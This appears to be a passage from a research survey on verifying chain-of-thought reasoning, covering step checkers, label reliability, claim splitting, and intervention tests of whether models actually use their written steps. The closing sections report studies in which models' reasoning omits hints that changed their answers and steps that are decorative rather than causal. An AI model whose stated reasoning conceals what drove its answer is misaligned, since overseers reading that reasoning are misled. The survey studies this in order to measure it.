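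| PaLM-2-L | 61.9 | 76.4 | 51.4 | 65.2 |
| GPT-3 | 35.6 | 71.9 | 37.1 | 56.7 |
| Flan-PaLM | 39.4 | 58.1 | 40.2 | 31.9 |
| Flan-UL2 | 41.5 | 54.4 | 29.3 | 29.3 |

Combining step verdicts raised macro-F1 for all four models. Some of this gain comes from the strict rule, which rejects many chains in a dataset where 80% are incorrect. Rejecting every chain would give a macro-F1 of 44, which is higher than three of the four models scored with a single verdict. Step verdicts improved recognition of correct chains for PaLM-2-L and GPT-3, made no difference for Flan-UL2 and worsened it for Flan-PaLM.

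On GRACE, judging the steps separately didn't have the same advantage. Gemma-4-31B scored 77.5 when it labelled all the steps in one call and 67.3 when it labelled them one at a time. Qwen3.5-27B scored 74.6 in one call and 75.6 one step at a time. Two small models that the researchers had trained separately for each format did slightly better with one call.

The REVEAL and GRACE results are compatible because the experiments compared different things. In REVEAL, the model that saw the whole chain gave one verdict, whereas in GRACE it explained and labeled every step. The REVEAL result therefore supports asking for step verdicts, and the GRACE result suggests that collecting them in a single call can work just as well. The models are also several years apart, and newer ones may handle long prompts more reliably.

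Giving the checker the whole chain may even help. In the bicycle example, the model's later correction makes the mistake easier to spot, but the input to a checker given only the preceding steps doesn't include that correction. Neither version in GRACE limits the premises to those a step needs, the change that helped most in Ling and colleagues' experiment with GPT-3.5.

Scores also fell without the list of error types, from 77.5 to 68.8 for Gemma and from 74.6 to 68.7 for Qwen3.5-27B. The shorter prompt without the list asked only for a yes/no judgment, so part of the drop may have come from not having to explain each verdict. Adding a short list of likely errors to a checker's prompt is still easy and worth trying.

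### Noticing an error and locating it

Repairing a chain requires knowing which step is wrong. *C2-Faith* (Mittal and Arike, 2026) tested how well the wrong step can be found, using 450 mathematical solutions with a median of 13 steps, all of which human labellers had marked as correct. A language model rewrote one step from the middle of each solution so that it no longer followed, for example by swapping a number or reversing an inequality. The other steps stayed the same, so the position of the error is known without asking an annotator.

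In the first test, the judge received the solution up to the altered step and had to classify whether that step followed. In the second, it received the whole solution and had to give the number of the faulty step or answer that there was none. Mittal and Arike repeated both tests with the original solutions to measure false alarms.

| Judge | One step: error caught | One step: false alarm | Whole chain: error reported | Whole chain: exact step found | Whole chain: false alarm |
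| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 82.7% | 11.4% | 89.3% | 57.6% | 54.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 94.7% | 29.6% | 88.4% | 55.8% | 49.3% |
| o4-mini | 92.0% | 10.4% | 94.2% | 68.0% | 40.4% |

Given the whole chain, the judges reported an error in about nine out of ten altered solutions but located it in only 56% to 68%. Mittal and Arike describe this as a gap between detection and localisation, but false alarms may explain part of it. The judges also found fault with 40% to 55% of the unaltered solutions. A judge with that many false alarms will often object to a sound step in an altered solution, and this counts as detecting the error even if the judge never noticed it.

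Checking every step separately might produce even more false alarms. If o4-mini wrongly rejected 10.4% of sound steps and its errors were independent, it would flag about 76% of sound 13-step solutions, compared with the 40.4% it flagged when it read them whole. A checker could instead read the whole chain once, then recheck the suspected step and those around it. When the judges reported an error, the step they chose was within two steps of the correct one 76% to 81% of the time. Their guesses were too early on average, so the steps just after the suspected one deserve particular attention.

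All three judges are old, and newer models would probably do better. But the errors that o4-mini missed tended to be in steps with fewer mathematical symbols, so mathematics may be relatively easy to check. A checker has less to calculate with when the error is in, for example, a sentence about two bands.

The judges were worse at noticing missing steps. Mittal and Arike removed 70% of the steps from the middle of each solution and had the judges rate its completeness from 0 to 4. The average ratings were still 2.9 to 3.3. GPT-4.1 gave 2.2 when it could see what was missing, but there are no human scores to check this against.

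### How reliable the human labels are

Agreement between annotators was 0.49 for attribution steps and 0.46 for logical steps in REVEAL, and 0.82 in GRACE. On these scales, 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce and 1 means perfect agreement. GRACE's measure is Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of steps on which two people agree and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. With about 38% of the steps unfaithful, $p_e$ is about 0.53, so a kappa of 0.82 means that the annotators agreed on a little over 91% of the steps.

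This doesn't show that GRACE's labels are that much more accurate. Jacovi and colleagues used five annotators per chain and four possible answers for attribution, and their figures include the most disputed chains. Pham and colleagues used two annotators, who gave yes/no answers and could first drop chains they considered unsuitable. These annotators could also see the correct final answer. If it influenced both in the same way, they would agree more often without necessarily being right more often.

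Agreement scores also depend on what counts as agreement. In *MR-Align* (2025), two people labelled each reasoning step with one or two of 15 strategies, a task unrelated to faithfulness. Their kappa was 0.51 when both had to choose exactly the same labels and 0.83 when one person's labels only had to include the other's.

Jacovi and colleagues set aside 224 chains, 18% of the total, because fewer than three of the five annotators agreed about some step. They then looked for the causes:

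- For attribution steps, the most common one (26%) was general knowledge that some annotators applied and others didn't, such as that an animal with prey is a predator.
- Another 24% involved the definitions of the labels, especially the line between partial support and none. A yes/no label would remove some of these disputes.
- For logical steps, 42% involved a calculation or unit that was hard to verify, and 31% an unclear reference or standard.

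Using a calculator and writing sub-questions that stand alone would address many of the disputes about logical steps. The published scores for REVEAL exclude all the disputed chains, so a checker will probably agree with people less often on unfiltered chains.

General knowledge causes a similar problem in the work of Ding and colleagues, who use a separate category for sentences that follow from the document only with outside knowledge. In their example, a summary credits the golfer Jack Nicklaus with six Masters titles, but the article mentions only his six green jackets, so the sentence is supported for a reader who knows what the jacket means. About 9% of the sentences belonged to this category. The prompted models identified few of them correctly and labelled most as faithful. A model used this way to check context faithfulness is therefore likely to accept some steps that the source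 alone doesn't support.

Some labels are wrong. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) used language models to pick out suspicious cases from 1,749 examples in fact-checking benchmarks, and the researchers inspected 344 by hand. They judged 159 ambiguous and 117 mislabelled, together almost 16% of the 1,749 examples. The researchers agreed with each other only 52.4% of the time during this inspection.

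People may also let a small error pass when the rest of a text is sound. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, looked for this in four sets of labelled summaries. They had five open models score every sentence, then tested whether the whole summary's label was closer to the lowest sentence score, as the strict rule requires, or to the average. The average correlated better with the labels for all five models on two sets, and for three of the five on the other two.

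The two datasets with the most consistent results are also the least reliable evidence. One, HaluEval, has 10,000 reference summaries counted as faithful and 10,000 hallucinated ones, so its labels seem to come from how the summaries were produced rather than from readers' judgments. In the other, more than half of the sampled "sentences" were fragments or too unclear to judge.

A follow-up experiment by Zhang and colleagues is more convincing and closer to labelling reasoning steps. They took single sentences that people had labelled and used a model to split each into about five claims. The average again correlated better with the human label in all ten comparisons. In 14% of the sentences labelled faithful in one set and 10% in the other, all five models marked some claim as unsupported. The researchers checked ten of these sentences from each set by hand and confirmed errors in four from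 the first set and five from the second. One sentence described support for a resolution as unanimous, although the source established only that a majority had voted for it.

If about half of such flags are right, roughly 5% of the sentences labelled faithful contain an error. Suppose the same is true of reasoning steps. If people label 38% of the steps unfaithful, a perfect checker would have an F1 of about 96 against their labels. If they label only 10% unfaithful, its F1 would be about 82, because almost a third of its correct alarms would be counted as false. A tester should therefore reread the steps where a strong checker and the labels disagree before counting them as the checker's mistakes.

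## When splitting a statement makes the check better or worse

Splitting the sentence about unanimous support for a resolution exposed an error that human labellers had missed. Errors in sub-answers can also be missed. For example, a checker may accept "James Mercer started The Shins in Albuquerque in 1992" because the person and city are right, even though the year is wrong. But each split also adds a check that can go wrong and a piece of text that can lose its context, and experiments have given mixed results on whether the benefits outweigh these risks.

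### What splitting can expose

*MiniCheck* gives an example from a broadcast interview. The model's sentence is that some airlines consider weather and labour problems beyond their control, "but experts disagree". In the interview, a commentator accepts the excuse for weather and rejects it for labour. The sentence contains four claims:

1. Some airlines argue that weather is beyond their control.
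2. Some airlines argue that labour problems are beyond their control.
3. Experts disagree about weather.
4. Experts disagree about labour problems.

Only the third lacks support. A checker that reads the whole sentence finds that the source mentions the airlines, both excuses and a disagreement, so it can easily miss that the disagreement covers only one excuse.

Splitting can also help with finding evidence. *CREDENCE* (Tran, Mai and Le, 2026) gives the example of a sentence that reports both a $50 billion stimulus and a fall in unemployment to 3.8%. A search for the whole sentence may return only articles about the stimulus, which leaves the unemployment figure without evidence. Searching for each claim separately avoids this.

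### Little gain when the evidence is already there

*MiniCheck* tested splitting on its benchmark of ten datasets. GPT-4 and seven smaller checkers judged each statement first as a whole and then as separate facts, typically two to four. A split statement passed only if every fact passed. The table shows balanced accuracy.

| Checker | Whole | Split | Change (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 75.3% | 75.6% | +0.3 |
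| SummaC, simpler version | 67.9% | 69.1% | +1.2 |
| AlignScore | 70.4% | 71.5% | +1.1 |
| MiniCheck, based on RoBERTa | 72.7% | 73.2% | +0.5 |
| MiniCheck, based on DeBERTa | 72.6% | 72.7% | +0.1 |
| MiniCheck, based on Flan-T5 | 74.7% | 73.3% | −1.4 |
| QAFactEval | 66.5% | 64.6% | −1.9 |
| SummaC, learned version | 62.1% | 58.8% | −3.3 |

Splitting statements slightly improved five checkers and made three worse, while raising the cost two to fourfold. GPT-4's cost rose from $107 to $212. *MiniCheck* recommends against splitting until it clearly improves accuracy.

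The strict rule probably causes some of the losses, since each extra fact is another chance for the checker to reject a sound statement. The MiniCheck models also have less to gain from splitting than most, because they are trained to check every fact in a statement at once.

This result applies to statements that already come with a source. The statements in one of the ten datasets were split in advance, with a separate search for each fact. *MiniCheck* notes that splitting may still be necessary for retrieval. It also recommends splitting to find which part of a rejected statement is wrong, since its models output only a score.

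Splitting a statement may help weak checkers more than strong ones because it gives them simpler claims to verify. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (Lu, Ziems and colleagues, 2025) cites *Decomposition Dilemmas* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2024) for this finding. GPT-4's gain of 0.3 points fits it, but the learned version of SummaC lost the most despite being one of the weakest checkers in the table.

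### Faults in the split itself

In *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026) list three ways splitting a statement can harm the check, citing Hu and colleagues among others. The split can produce too many fragments, lose context that a part needs, or leave references unresolved.

Unresolved references are easy to overlook. *CREDENCE* splits a sentence about Albert Einstein into one claim about special relativity and another that begins "He received the Nobel Prize". If a program checks only that every name in the original appears somewhere in the output, it finds "Albert Einstein" in the first claim and reports no problem. But the second claim can't be checked on its own because it doesn't identify "He", so Tran and colleagues test each part separately and replace the pronoun. They let the language model attempt only one repair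 because its rewriting can create new compound claims while fixing old ones.

How much these faults matter depends on the splitter. *VetScore* (2026), a method for checking long answers to veterinary questions, includes a manual check of 120 splits. Eleven had problems, mostly slight changes of meaning or incomplete splitting. Correcting these by hand and rerunning the pipeline changed the scores of the affected answers by 0.07 on average, or 0.006 over all 120. A reasonably good splitter may therefore add little noise, and other causes have to explain most of the disappointing results.

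### Matching the evidence to the parts

In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026) argue that whether splitting helps depends partly on the evidence each part receives. They split 399 complex claims from Twitter rumours about five news events into 1,169 sub-claims. Annotators read news articles published within two days of each event, labelled every sub-claim true, false or unverified, and marked the sentences that justified the label.

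Qwen3-14B, an open reasoning model, then judged the whole claims under several conditions. Some conditions paired each sub-claim with only the sentences marked for it, while others repeated all the articles for the claim after every sub-claim. Some conditions also included a label for each sub-claim, either from the annotators or predicted by a model.

The conditions don't all cover the same claims. The researchers dropped claims whose own label was "unverified", leaving 274 of the 399. The rows with predicted labels seem to use only the test split, which, judging by the published percentages, contains just 55 true or false claims.

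| What the model sees | Claims scored | Macro-F1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whole claim, all evidence | 274 | 0.564 |
| Parts with human labels, own evidence | 274 | 0.627 |
| Parts with human labels, all evidence | 274 | 0.587 |
| Parts without labels, own evidence | 274 | 0.549 |
| Parts without labels, all evidence | 274 | 0.581 |
| Parts with Qwen's labels, own evidence | probably 55 | 0.596 |
| Parts with Qwen's labels, all evidence | probably 55 | 0.434 |

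Among the rows with 274 claims, giving each part its own evidence raised F1 by 0.040 when the model also had the human labels and lowered it by 0.032 when it didn't. Only the combination of human labels and separate evidence was clearly better than judging the whole claim, but it is also the least realistic condition because both inputs contain much of the answer. The labels mark which parts are true, and the annotators chose the evidence to justify those labels.

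The drop from 0.627 to 0.434 is harder to interpret because the two figures probably come from different sets of claims. But 0.434 is poor on any set. Answering "true" every time would score about 0.41, and the model's balanced accuracy in this condition was 44%, below the 50% expected from guessing. With the same predicted labels but separate evidence, F1 was 0.596. That comparison seems to use the same 55 claims, so it better supports the argument that evidence has to match the parts.

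Akhter and colleagues also tested two other datasets, without labels and with all the evidence repeated after every part. On 163 claims about COVID-19, splitting made no clear difference to F1 (0.737 for whole claims, 0.725 for split ones). On 1,181 claims from several domains, it lowered F1 from 0.755 to 0.688. Repeating the same articles makes the prompt much longer without adding new information.

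Even with the human labels, F1 reached only 0.627. One reason may be that a claim's label doesn't always follow from the labels of its parts. A tweet about the 2015 Germanwings crash gave the airline, route and place correctly but put 148 people on board instead of 150. The annotators marked the number false, but the tweet as a whole counts as true because it is mostly right and was posted in the first hours after the crash. The prompt for whole claims similarly includes the instruction to "avoid requiring perfection". A checker that requires every part to be true would reject the tweet and be scored as wrong. In a reasoning chain, rejecting it would be right, since a later step might use the number.

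### Undecided parts and wrong verdicts

When a checker can't determine whether part of a statement is true, it can return "undecided" or guess. Suppose both dates in the band chain are right, but the checker can't find Paramore's. If it guesses "false", the stage that combines the verdicts may reject a sound chain. If it returns "undecided", that stage can still weigh the evidence itself, or the pipeline can search again. Akhter and colleagues conclude that abstaining spreads fewer errors than giving a confident wrong answer.

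Their evidence comes from comparing Qwen's predicted labels with those of a smaller graph-based classifier. Qwen was better at labelling sub-claims, with a macro-F1 of 57% against 46%, and it abstained on 16% of them, compared with 35% for the classifier. Yet with separate evidence, the two sets of labels led to almost the same result after the final stage, 0.596 for Qwen's and 0.584 for the classifier's. The researchers attribute this to the classifier's abstentions, but the classifier's result varied by 0.12 between runs, so chance could also explain the similarity.

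The small classifier also found almost no false sub-claims. Its recall and precision imply that it marked 13 as false and got two right, while Qwen marked 58 and got 16 right. The same figures imply that 51 of the 240 sub-claims (21%) are false, but the test set's published label counts put the share at 9%. About 21% of the whole claims are false, so the analysis may have scored the sub-claims against the wrong labels.

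The argument for abstaining still makes sense only if the rule for combining verdicts responds to "undecided" with something other than rejection, such as another search or a person's judgment. A rule that fails a chain whenever any part is not supported will reject a sound chain after an abstention, just as it would after a wrong "false".

### Two results on the same numerical claims

*QuanTemp* (2024), a benchmark of real claims about quantities and dates, reports that splitting raised macro-F1 by 31.6%. Comparisons were the hardest claims, because a checker has to look up each quantity and then reason about them together. Splitting sometimes broke a claim into pieces so small that the verdict was wrong, and sometimes left a compound claim whole, so the checker retrieved too little information.

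In *Think Right, Not More*, Chungkham et al. (2025) found no such benefit on the same benchmark. They had Llama 3.1 8B write ten reasoning chains for each claim, then chose a verdict either by majority vote or with a second model trained to pick the best chain. Adding sub-questions changed macro-F1 from 46.2 to 46.4 with the vote and from 53.2 to 51.8 with the trained selector.

The drop with the selector comes entirely from claims labelled "conflicting", which are partly right and partly wrong. F1 on these fell from 40.3 to 35.2, while the average for true and false claims rose slightly. This is surprising because splitting should help with claims like these, whose parts differ in accuracy.

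Chungkham and colleagues blame sub-questions about side issues, which can draw the model away from a correct line of reasoning. They describe a similar error that occurred without any splitting. The claim was that Kenyans abroad sent home over 400 billion shillings in 2021. One piece of evidence gave the same figure, and another gave $3,718 million, which is about the same amount. The model mistook the difference in currency for a disagreement and labelled the claim conflicting. A sub-question about the dollar figure would give it another chance to make this mistake.

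Chungkham and colleagues also suggest that sub-questions add little because ten attempts already cover the different aspects of a claim. This could reconcile the two results if *QuanTemp*'s gain came from a checker that considered each claim only once. But the 2025 experiment doesn't test this directly, because it has no condition with sub-questions and a single attempt. The systems also differ, since the *QuanTemp* analysis covers trained NLI models and the 2025 experiment used a prompted language model.

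### Giving the unsplit check equally many judgments

A split statement gets several judgments, and one rejection is enough to fail it. Splitting might therefore catch some errors simply because there are more chances to reject the statement. Zhang, Roy and Yang (2027) controlled for this in *Optimizing Query Decomposition for Reliable Validation*.

DecoVal checks database queries instead of prose. It cuts a query into blocks that combine into exactly the original, and gives each block its own written requirement. The test used 305 queries that a language model had written to answer ordinary questions, and 243 of them were wrong. GPT-5.6 Sol judged the blocks. For the control, it judged the whole query as many times as there were blocks, four on average, and one rejection was again enough to reject the query.

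| Method | Wrong queries caught (of 243) | Correct queries accepted (of 62) | Balanced accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole query, judged once | 61 | 55 | 56.9% |
| Whole query, judged repeatedly | 83 | 55 | 61.4% |
| Equally many blocks, cut at random | 95 | 52 | 61.5% |
| DecoVal's blocks | 97 | 53 | 62.7% |

DecoVal caught 36 more errors than a single judgment did. Repeating the judgment without splitting, as a control, accounts for 22 of them, and splitting accounts for the other 14. DecoVal's balanced accuracy was only 1.3 points higher than that of repeated judgments, because DecoVal also rejected two more correct queries.

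Repeating a check helps only if the checker's answers vary. A small entailment classifier normally gives the same score each time it is run on the same two texts, so checking a statement four times would not change the result. A prompted model's answers can vary, so any comparison between checking a statement whole and checking it in parts should include repeated checks of the whole statement.

Smaller blocks made rejection even more likely. With about eight blocks per query, each of three models caught 27 to 35 percentage points more errors than with whole queries but accepted 29 to 35 points fewer correct queries. For two of the models, balanced accuracy hardly changed at any block size, so splitting more finely had much the same effect as a stricter threshold.

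People may benefit more than models from splitting. In a study with 20 students who knew the query language, participants rejected an incorrect query in 4 of 11 cases when they saw it whole and in 10 of 11 when they saw DecoVal's blocks. In nine of those ten rejections, participants identified the faulty block or one that used its output. They accepted every correct query in both conditions. The difference is large, but its exact size is uncertain because the study covered only two questions. There is a stronger reason to keep steps small when a person will check the chain than when a classifier will.

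### Learning how finely to split

The best size for a part depends on the checker. Lu and colleagues measure size as

$$\text{atomicity} = \log_2(\text{number of facts}),$$

so a claim with one fact has atomicity 0 and a claim with four has atomicity 2. With retrieved evidence, a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters was most confident about single facts. A T5 model trained for fact-checking was most confident about claims that contained four.

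They trained a small policy to decide, again and again, whether to split a claim in two or leave it. The reward is the change in the checker's confidence,

$$r = \overline{\text{Conf}}(\text{parts}) - \text{Conf}(\text{original}), \qquad \text{Conf} = |P(\text{true}) - P(\text{false})|,$$

where the bar means the average over the new parts. This requires no labels for the parts, but a confident mistake earns as much as a confident correct answer.

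With the policy, accuracy rose by an average of 0.12 on claims generated by Perplexity AI that contained two or four facts. On ChatGPT claims, the checker mostly became more confident without becoming more accurate. For ChatGPT claims with four facts, the policy was less accurate than all four other splitting methods under each of three ways of prompting the checker. With retrieval, for example, it scored 0.65 and the others scored 0.81 to 0.89.

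Part of this pattern may have little to do with the quality of the splits. Several of the other methods score exactly 0.835 on the ChatGPT claims and exactly 0.392 on the Perplexity claims, which suggests that they gave every claim the same verdict. That verdict was presumably a rejection, since one failed part is enough to reject a claim. A method that rejects everything scores well on a dataset where most claims are false and poorly on one where most are true.

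Magomere and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write the parts as well as choose their size. The training reward combined the checker's score with a list of quality criteria, such as whether a part keeps necessary qualifiers and names what it refers to. The results below are averages over six test settings.

| Splitting method | Parts per input | Macro-F1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lu and colleagues' policy | 1.66 | 65.9 |
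| Magomere and colleagues' trained model | 8.14 | 71.8 |
| VeriScore prompt | 8.33 | 69.8 |
| FActScore prompt | 22.92 | 65.5 |

An intermediate number of parts worked best, though the comparison is loose. Lu and colleagues' policy used its own checker, and some of the figures for the two prompts come from earlier work with a similar setup. The two extremes failed in different ways. On one set of long chatbot responses, the policy that produced the fewest parts correctly identified 94% of the supported responses but only 8% of the unsupported ones. The FActScore prompt produced many overlapping or trivial parts, such as the claim that 12 February 2025 is a date.

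Training the splitter on the checker's score alone led to fewer, larger parts and hurt performance on a dataset not used in training. Macro-F1 on that dataset was 68.6 with no training, 64.9 with the better of two rewards based only on the checker, and 67.2 with the full method. A splitter can evidently overfit to one checker and one kind of text. For a few hundred sub-answers, it is more sensible to choose the size of the parts by trying two or three sizes on labelled examples than by training a splitter.

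### True parts that mislead together

Splitting a statement can hide errors that come from how its parts combine. Checking whole queries caught 13 errors that DecoVal missed. In one that Zhang and colleagues describe, an early operation keeps rows that have no match, which is harmless at that point. A later operation groups the rows and turns each unmatched one into an extra line in the result. DecoVal had put the two operations in different blocks, and each looked right on its own.

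A query split into blocks is guaranteed to be correct if the blocks combine into exactly the original, the descriptions passed between them are consistent, and every block does what it should. Splitting prose into a list of separate facts offers no such guarantee, because the list loses the conclusions readers draw from the order of sentences, from what the text leaves out, and from their guess about whom a pronoun refers to.

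Here is an invented case. The source reads: "James Mercer's band Flake Music had been active in Albuquerque since 1992. In 1996 he started The Shins there as a side project." From this, a model writes: "James Mercer started The Shins in Albuquerque. His band had been active there since 1992." The check goes like this:

1. The splitter produces "James Mercer started The Shins in Albuquerque" and "James Mercer's band had been active in Albuquerque since 1992".
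2. The source supports the first claim in its second sentence and the second claim in its first.
3. Both parts pass, so the text passes.

Yet most readers will take "his band" to mean The Shins and conclude that they had been active since 1992. If the question is whether The Shins are older than a band formed in 1994, that misreading reverses the answer. The check would have caught the problem if the splitter had replaced "his band" with "The Shins", because the source contradicts the resulting claim. Replacing it with "Flake Music" makes the claim true, so it passes, but the text people read is still misleading.

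The order of statements can mislead in the same way. "The company recalled the drug. Three patients died" suggests that the deaths followed the recall, even if the source puts them before it. Omissions are harder to detect. A report that patients improved by 30% on a treatment can be accurate and still mislead if patients on a placebo improved just as much.

A tester can check order and identity by writing the implied relation as an extra statement, such as "The deaths happened after the recall" or "The band active since 1992 was The Shins", and checking it like any other. Magomere and colleagues' prompt tells the model to identify relations of time, cause and comparison before splitting a sentence, so that the parts can keep them. Neither method helps with omissions, because the missing fact is in the source and not in the text. To find it, the checker has to start from the source and look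 for anything that would change the conclusion.

Checking the whole statement as well as its parts also helps. When Zhang and colleagues rejected any query that failed either check, they caught 110 of the 243 wrong queries instead of 97, with at most two more false rejections. More than half of the wrong queries still passed both checks.

### Rules for deciding

1. Leave a sub-answer whole if it states one fact and its source passage is at hand. Good sub-questions mostly produce answers of this kind, so the chain has already had the split it needs.

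2. Split a sub-answer whose facts are likely to appear in different places, and search for each part separately. If every part would receive the same long passage, try the whole statement first.

3. When a compound statement fails, split it to find the faulty part. This adds cost only for the failures. Where a missed error would be serious, split the statements that pass too, since a false part may be hiding in one of them.

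4. Before splitting everything, label a sample and compare three versions: the whole statement judged once, the whole judged as many times as there are parts, and the parts. Record the share of errors caught and the share of sound statements rejected. Repeat the comparison after changing the checker, because the best size may change with it.

5. Keep "undecided" as a separate verdict and send those parts to another search or a person.

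6. Keep the original wording next to the parts. Check it once as a whole, and add a statement for any sequence, cause or identity that a reader would infer from it.

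## Reasoning that is supported by the source but not used by the model

An entailment classifier receives only a source and some written text, whether it checks a statement whole or in parts. If two models write the same sentences from the same source, the classifier gives both the same result, even if only one model used those sentences to reach its answer. Passing the check therefore can't establish process faithfulness. Establishing it requires a test that intervenes on the model, and recent results from such tests are harder to interpret than they look.

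### Two models, one text

The stricter definition of faithfulness in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* requires a model to calculate its answer from the written step $e_2$, as $f_2(e_2)$. The paper contrasts this with a skip-step model, which calculates the answer directly from the problem $e_1$, as $f(e_1)$, whatever it has written in between. If the step is correct, then $e_2 = f_1(e_1)$, where $f_1$ is the correct rule for getting from the problem to the step, and

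$$f_2(e_2) = f_2(f_1(e_1)) = f(e_1).$$

Both kinds of model write the same step and answer, so even a perfect classifier can't distinguish them. Their answers differ only when someone changes $e_2$ but not $e_1$.

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, split process faithfulness into three properties. A chain is sufficient if it largely determines the answer, complete if the prompt adds nothing about the answer that the chain lacks, and necessary if changing the chain changes the answer. They write that necessity "cannot be read off transcripts alone". *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) gives an example from a single mathematics problem, where three interventions raised the paper's overall measure of unfaithfulness from 0.05 to between 0.17 and 0.22, while the written derivation stayed valid and kept the same number of steps.

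A text check is still useful, mostly when a chain fails it. If a chain says that another band formed in 1996 and Paramore in 2004, then concludes that Paramore formed first, the written steps don't lead to the answer. The model either made a mistake or used something it didn't write down, such as a user's suggestion. A pass would be indirect evidence of process faithfulness if models that rely on their steps passed more often than models that don't. But testing this requires another way to identify which models rely on their steps.

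### Removing one step at a time

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, tested 16 models on up to six tasks. They removed one sentence of a chain at a time and asked the model for the answer again. Necessity is the share of removals that changed the answer. They also showed the model each sentence alone. Sufficiency is the share of sentences from which the model recovered the original answer. The test costs about $1–2 per model and task and doesn't require access to a model's internals.

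| Model | Necessity, film reviews | Sufficiency, film reviews | Necessity, school mathematics | Sufficiency, school mathematics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1% | 98.2% | 8.8% | 80.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.8% | 91.4% | 4.8% | 88.7% |
| Grok-4, reasoning mode | 1.4% | 96.8% | 15.7% | 83.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 37.1% | 60.7% | 28.4% | 70.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1, 32B version | 39.8% | 44.3% | 91.3% | 5.7% |
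| o4-mini | 88.3% | 1.6% | 87.5% | 1.7% |

On these two tasks, every general-purpose model except MiniMax-M2.5 had a necessity below 18%. Necessity for o4-mini was 74% to 88% on five of the six tasks and 24% on medical questions. Basu and Chakraborty conclude that most models' reasoning is decorative, and that reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks makes the steps matter.

The o4-mini figures are doubtful. The film-review task has only two possible answers, and the sufficiency prompt contains the review itself as well as the sentence. Random guessing would recover the original answer half the time, so to score 1.6%, o4-mini would have had to choose the opposite answer almost every time. More likely, many replies were blank or unreadable and the program counted them as changed answers. The researchers had already found one error of this type, a faulty parser that put Claude's necessity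 on a news-classification task at 73% instead of 3.5%. Kimi-K2.5's results without a chain look similar, at 0% to 3% on the film reviews.

This also weakens the conclusion about reinforcement learning, for which o4-mini is a main example. Basu and Chakraborty themselves cite a study in which reinforcement learning on correct answers lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 points.

Unreadable replies can't explain the low figures, because they would have raised them. But the figures could be low because the prompt again includes the review and all the other sentences, and GPT-5.4 can classify "very, very slow" as negative with little help. A chain's conclusion can also reveal the answer. In the researchers' medical illustration, the last of 11 steps names the diagnosis and the answer, so removing the third step, about a blood test, leaves both in place.

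### When a model can do without a step

The main objection to removal tests is that a model may work out the missing step again. If a tester deletes Paramore's founding date, the model can recall 2004, compare it with 1996 and answer yes. It has then used the date without needing the sentence that stated it. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) found that most steps in mathematical chains are removable in this sense, because the correct answer can still be reached from the remaining text.

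Basu and Chakraborty reply with a calculation. If a model has $k$ independent routes to its answer, removing a step disrupts at most one of them, so necessity should be at most $1/k$. They infer that GPT-5.4, with a necessity of 0.1%, would need at least 1,000 routes to judge a film review, which is absurd. But the inequality gives the opposite bound:

$$\text{necessity} \le \frac{1}{k} \quad \Rightarrow \quad k \le \frac{1}{\text{necessity}},$$

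so 1,000 is the most routes the model could have, not the fewest. Two are enough to bring necessity down to zero. If one route fails, the other still produces the answer.

Their second reply is that shuffling the sentences gave results consistent with those from removing them. But shuffling leaves every sentence in the prompt, so it can't show whether a model makes up for a missing one.

Removal can even rank models the wrong way round. Jia and colleagues compared Qwen3-8B with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B on science questions where a hint had changed the model's answer. Qwen's chains acknowledged the hint's influence in 89.4% of cases and DeepSeek's in 54.3%, so the researchers treated Qwen as the more faithful model. They then blocked the answer's access to the chain and measured how far the probabilities of the possible answers shifted:

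$$\text{KL-Nec} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(p(A \mid P, C) \,\|\, p(A \mid P)\bigr),$$

where $P$ is the prompt, $C$ the chain and $A$ the answer. The shift should have been larger for Qwen, but it was smaller. One possible reason is that the hint was still in the prompt, so a model that had openly followed it could follow it again without the chain. Measures based on the answer's sensitivity to small changes in the prompt and chain gave the expected order. With only two models, and acknowledgement of the hint as the standard, this is a warning about removal rather than proof that the other measures are right.

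A step's position in the chain also matters. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) cut chains off after each sentence and found that confidence in the final answer usually jumps at a single point. The jump came after 13% to 23% of the chain in Gemma 4 and after 43% to 68% in gpt-oss-20b. They included only chains that had made a clear difference to the answer. On hard mathematics problems, changing 20% of the numbers before the jump left gpt-oss-20b's answer unchanged in 61% of runs, compared with 95% for numbers after it.

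The later steps often include phrases suggesting that the model is rechecking its work. A source or a calculator might confirm every one of these steps, even though the answer was already settled. Scalena and colleagues say the steps have little or no influence, which is slightly too strong, because 28% of the answers changed when half of the later numbers were changed.

Low necessity is therefore weak evidence against a chain when the model can easily recover what the tester removed. As with a withheld passage, replacing a step with a false one is more informative than deleting it. It also helps to use questions that the model can't answer immediately. When Basu and Chakraborty wrote film reviews with conflicting signals, such as terrible acting and a beautiful story, the necessity of Claude's reasoning steps was 35%, versus 3% for reviews with one clear signal.

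### Hints that the chain leaves out

Recent hint studies count only cases where a hint changed the model's answer, and a judge then checks whether the chain mentions the hint. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), for example, the hint is a sentence saying that a Stanford professor prefers a choice the model didn't pick at first.

In Anthropic's 2025 study of this kind, when a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. *Lie to Me* extended the test to 12 open-weight reasoning models, with 498 questions and six kinds of hint. Acknowledgment rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. They also varied by kind of hint, and models acknowledged a user's suggested answer in only 53.9% of cases.

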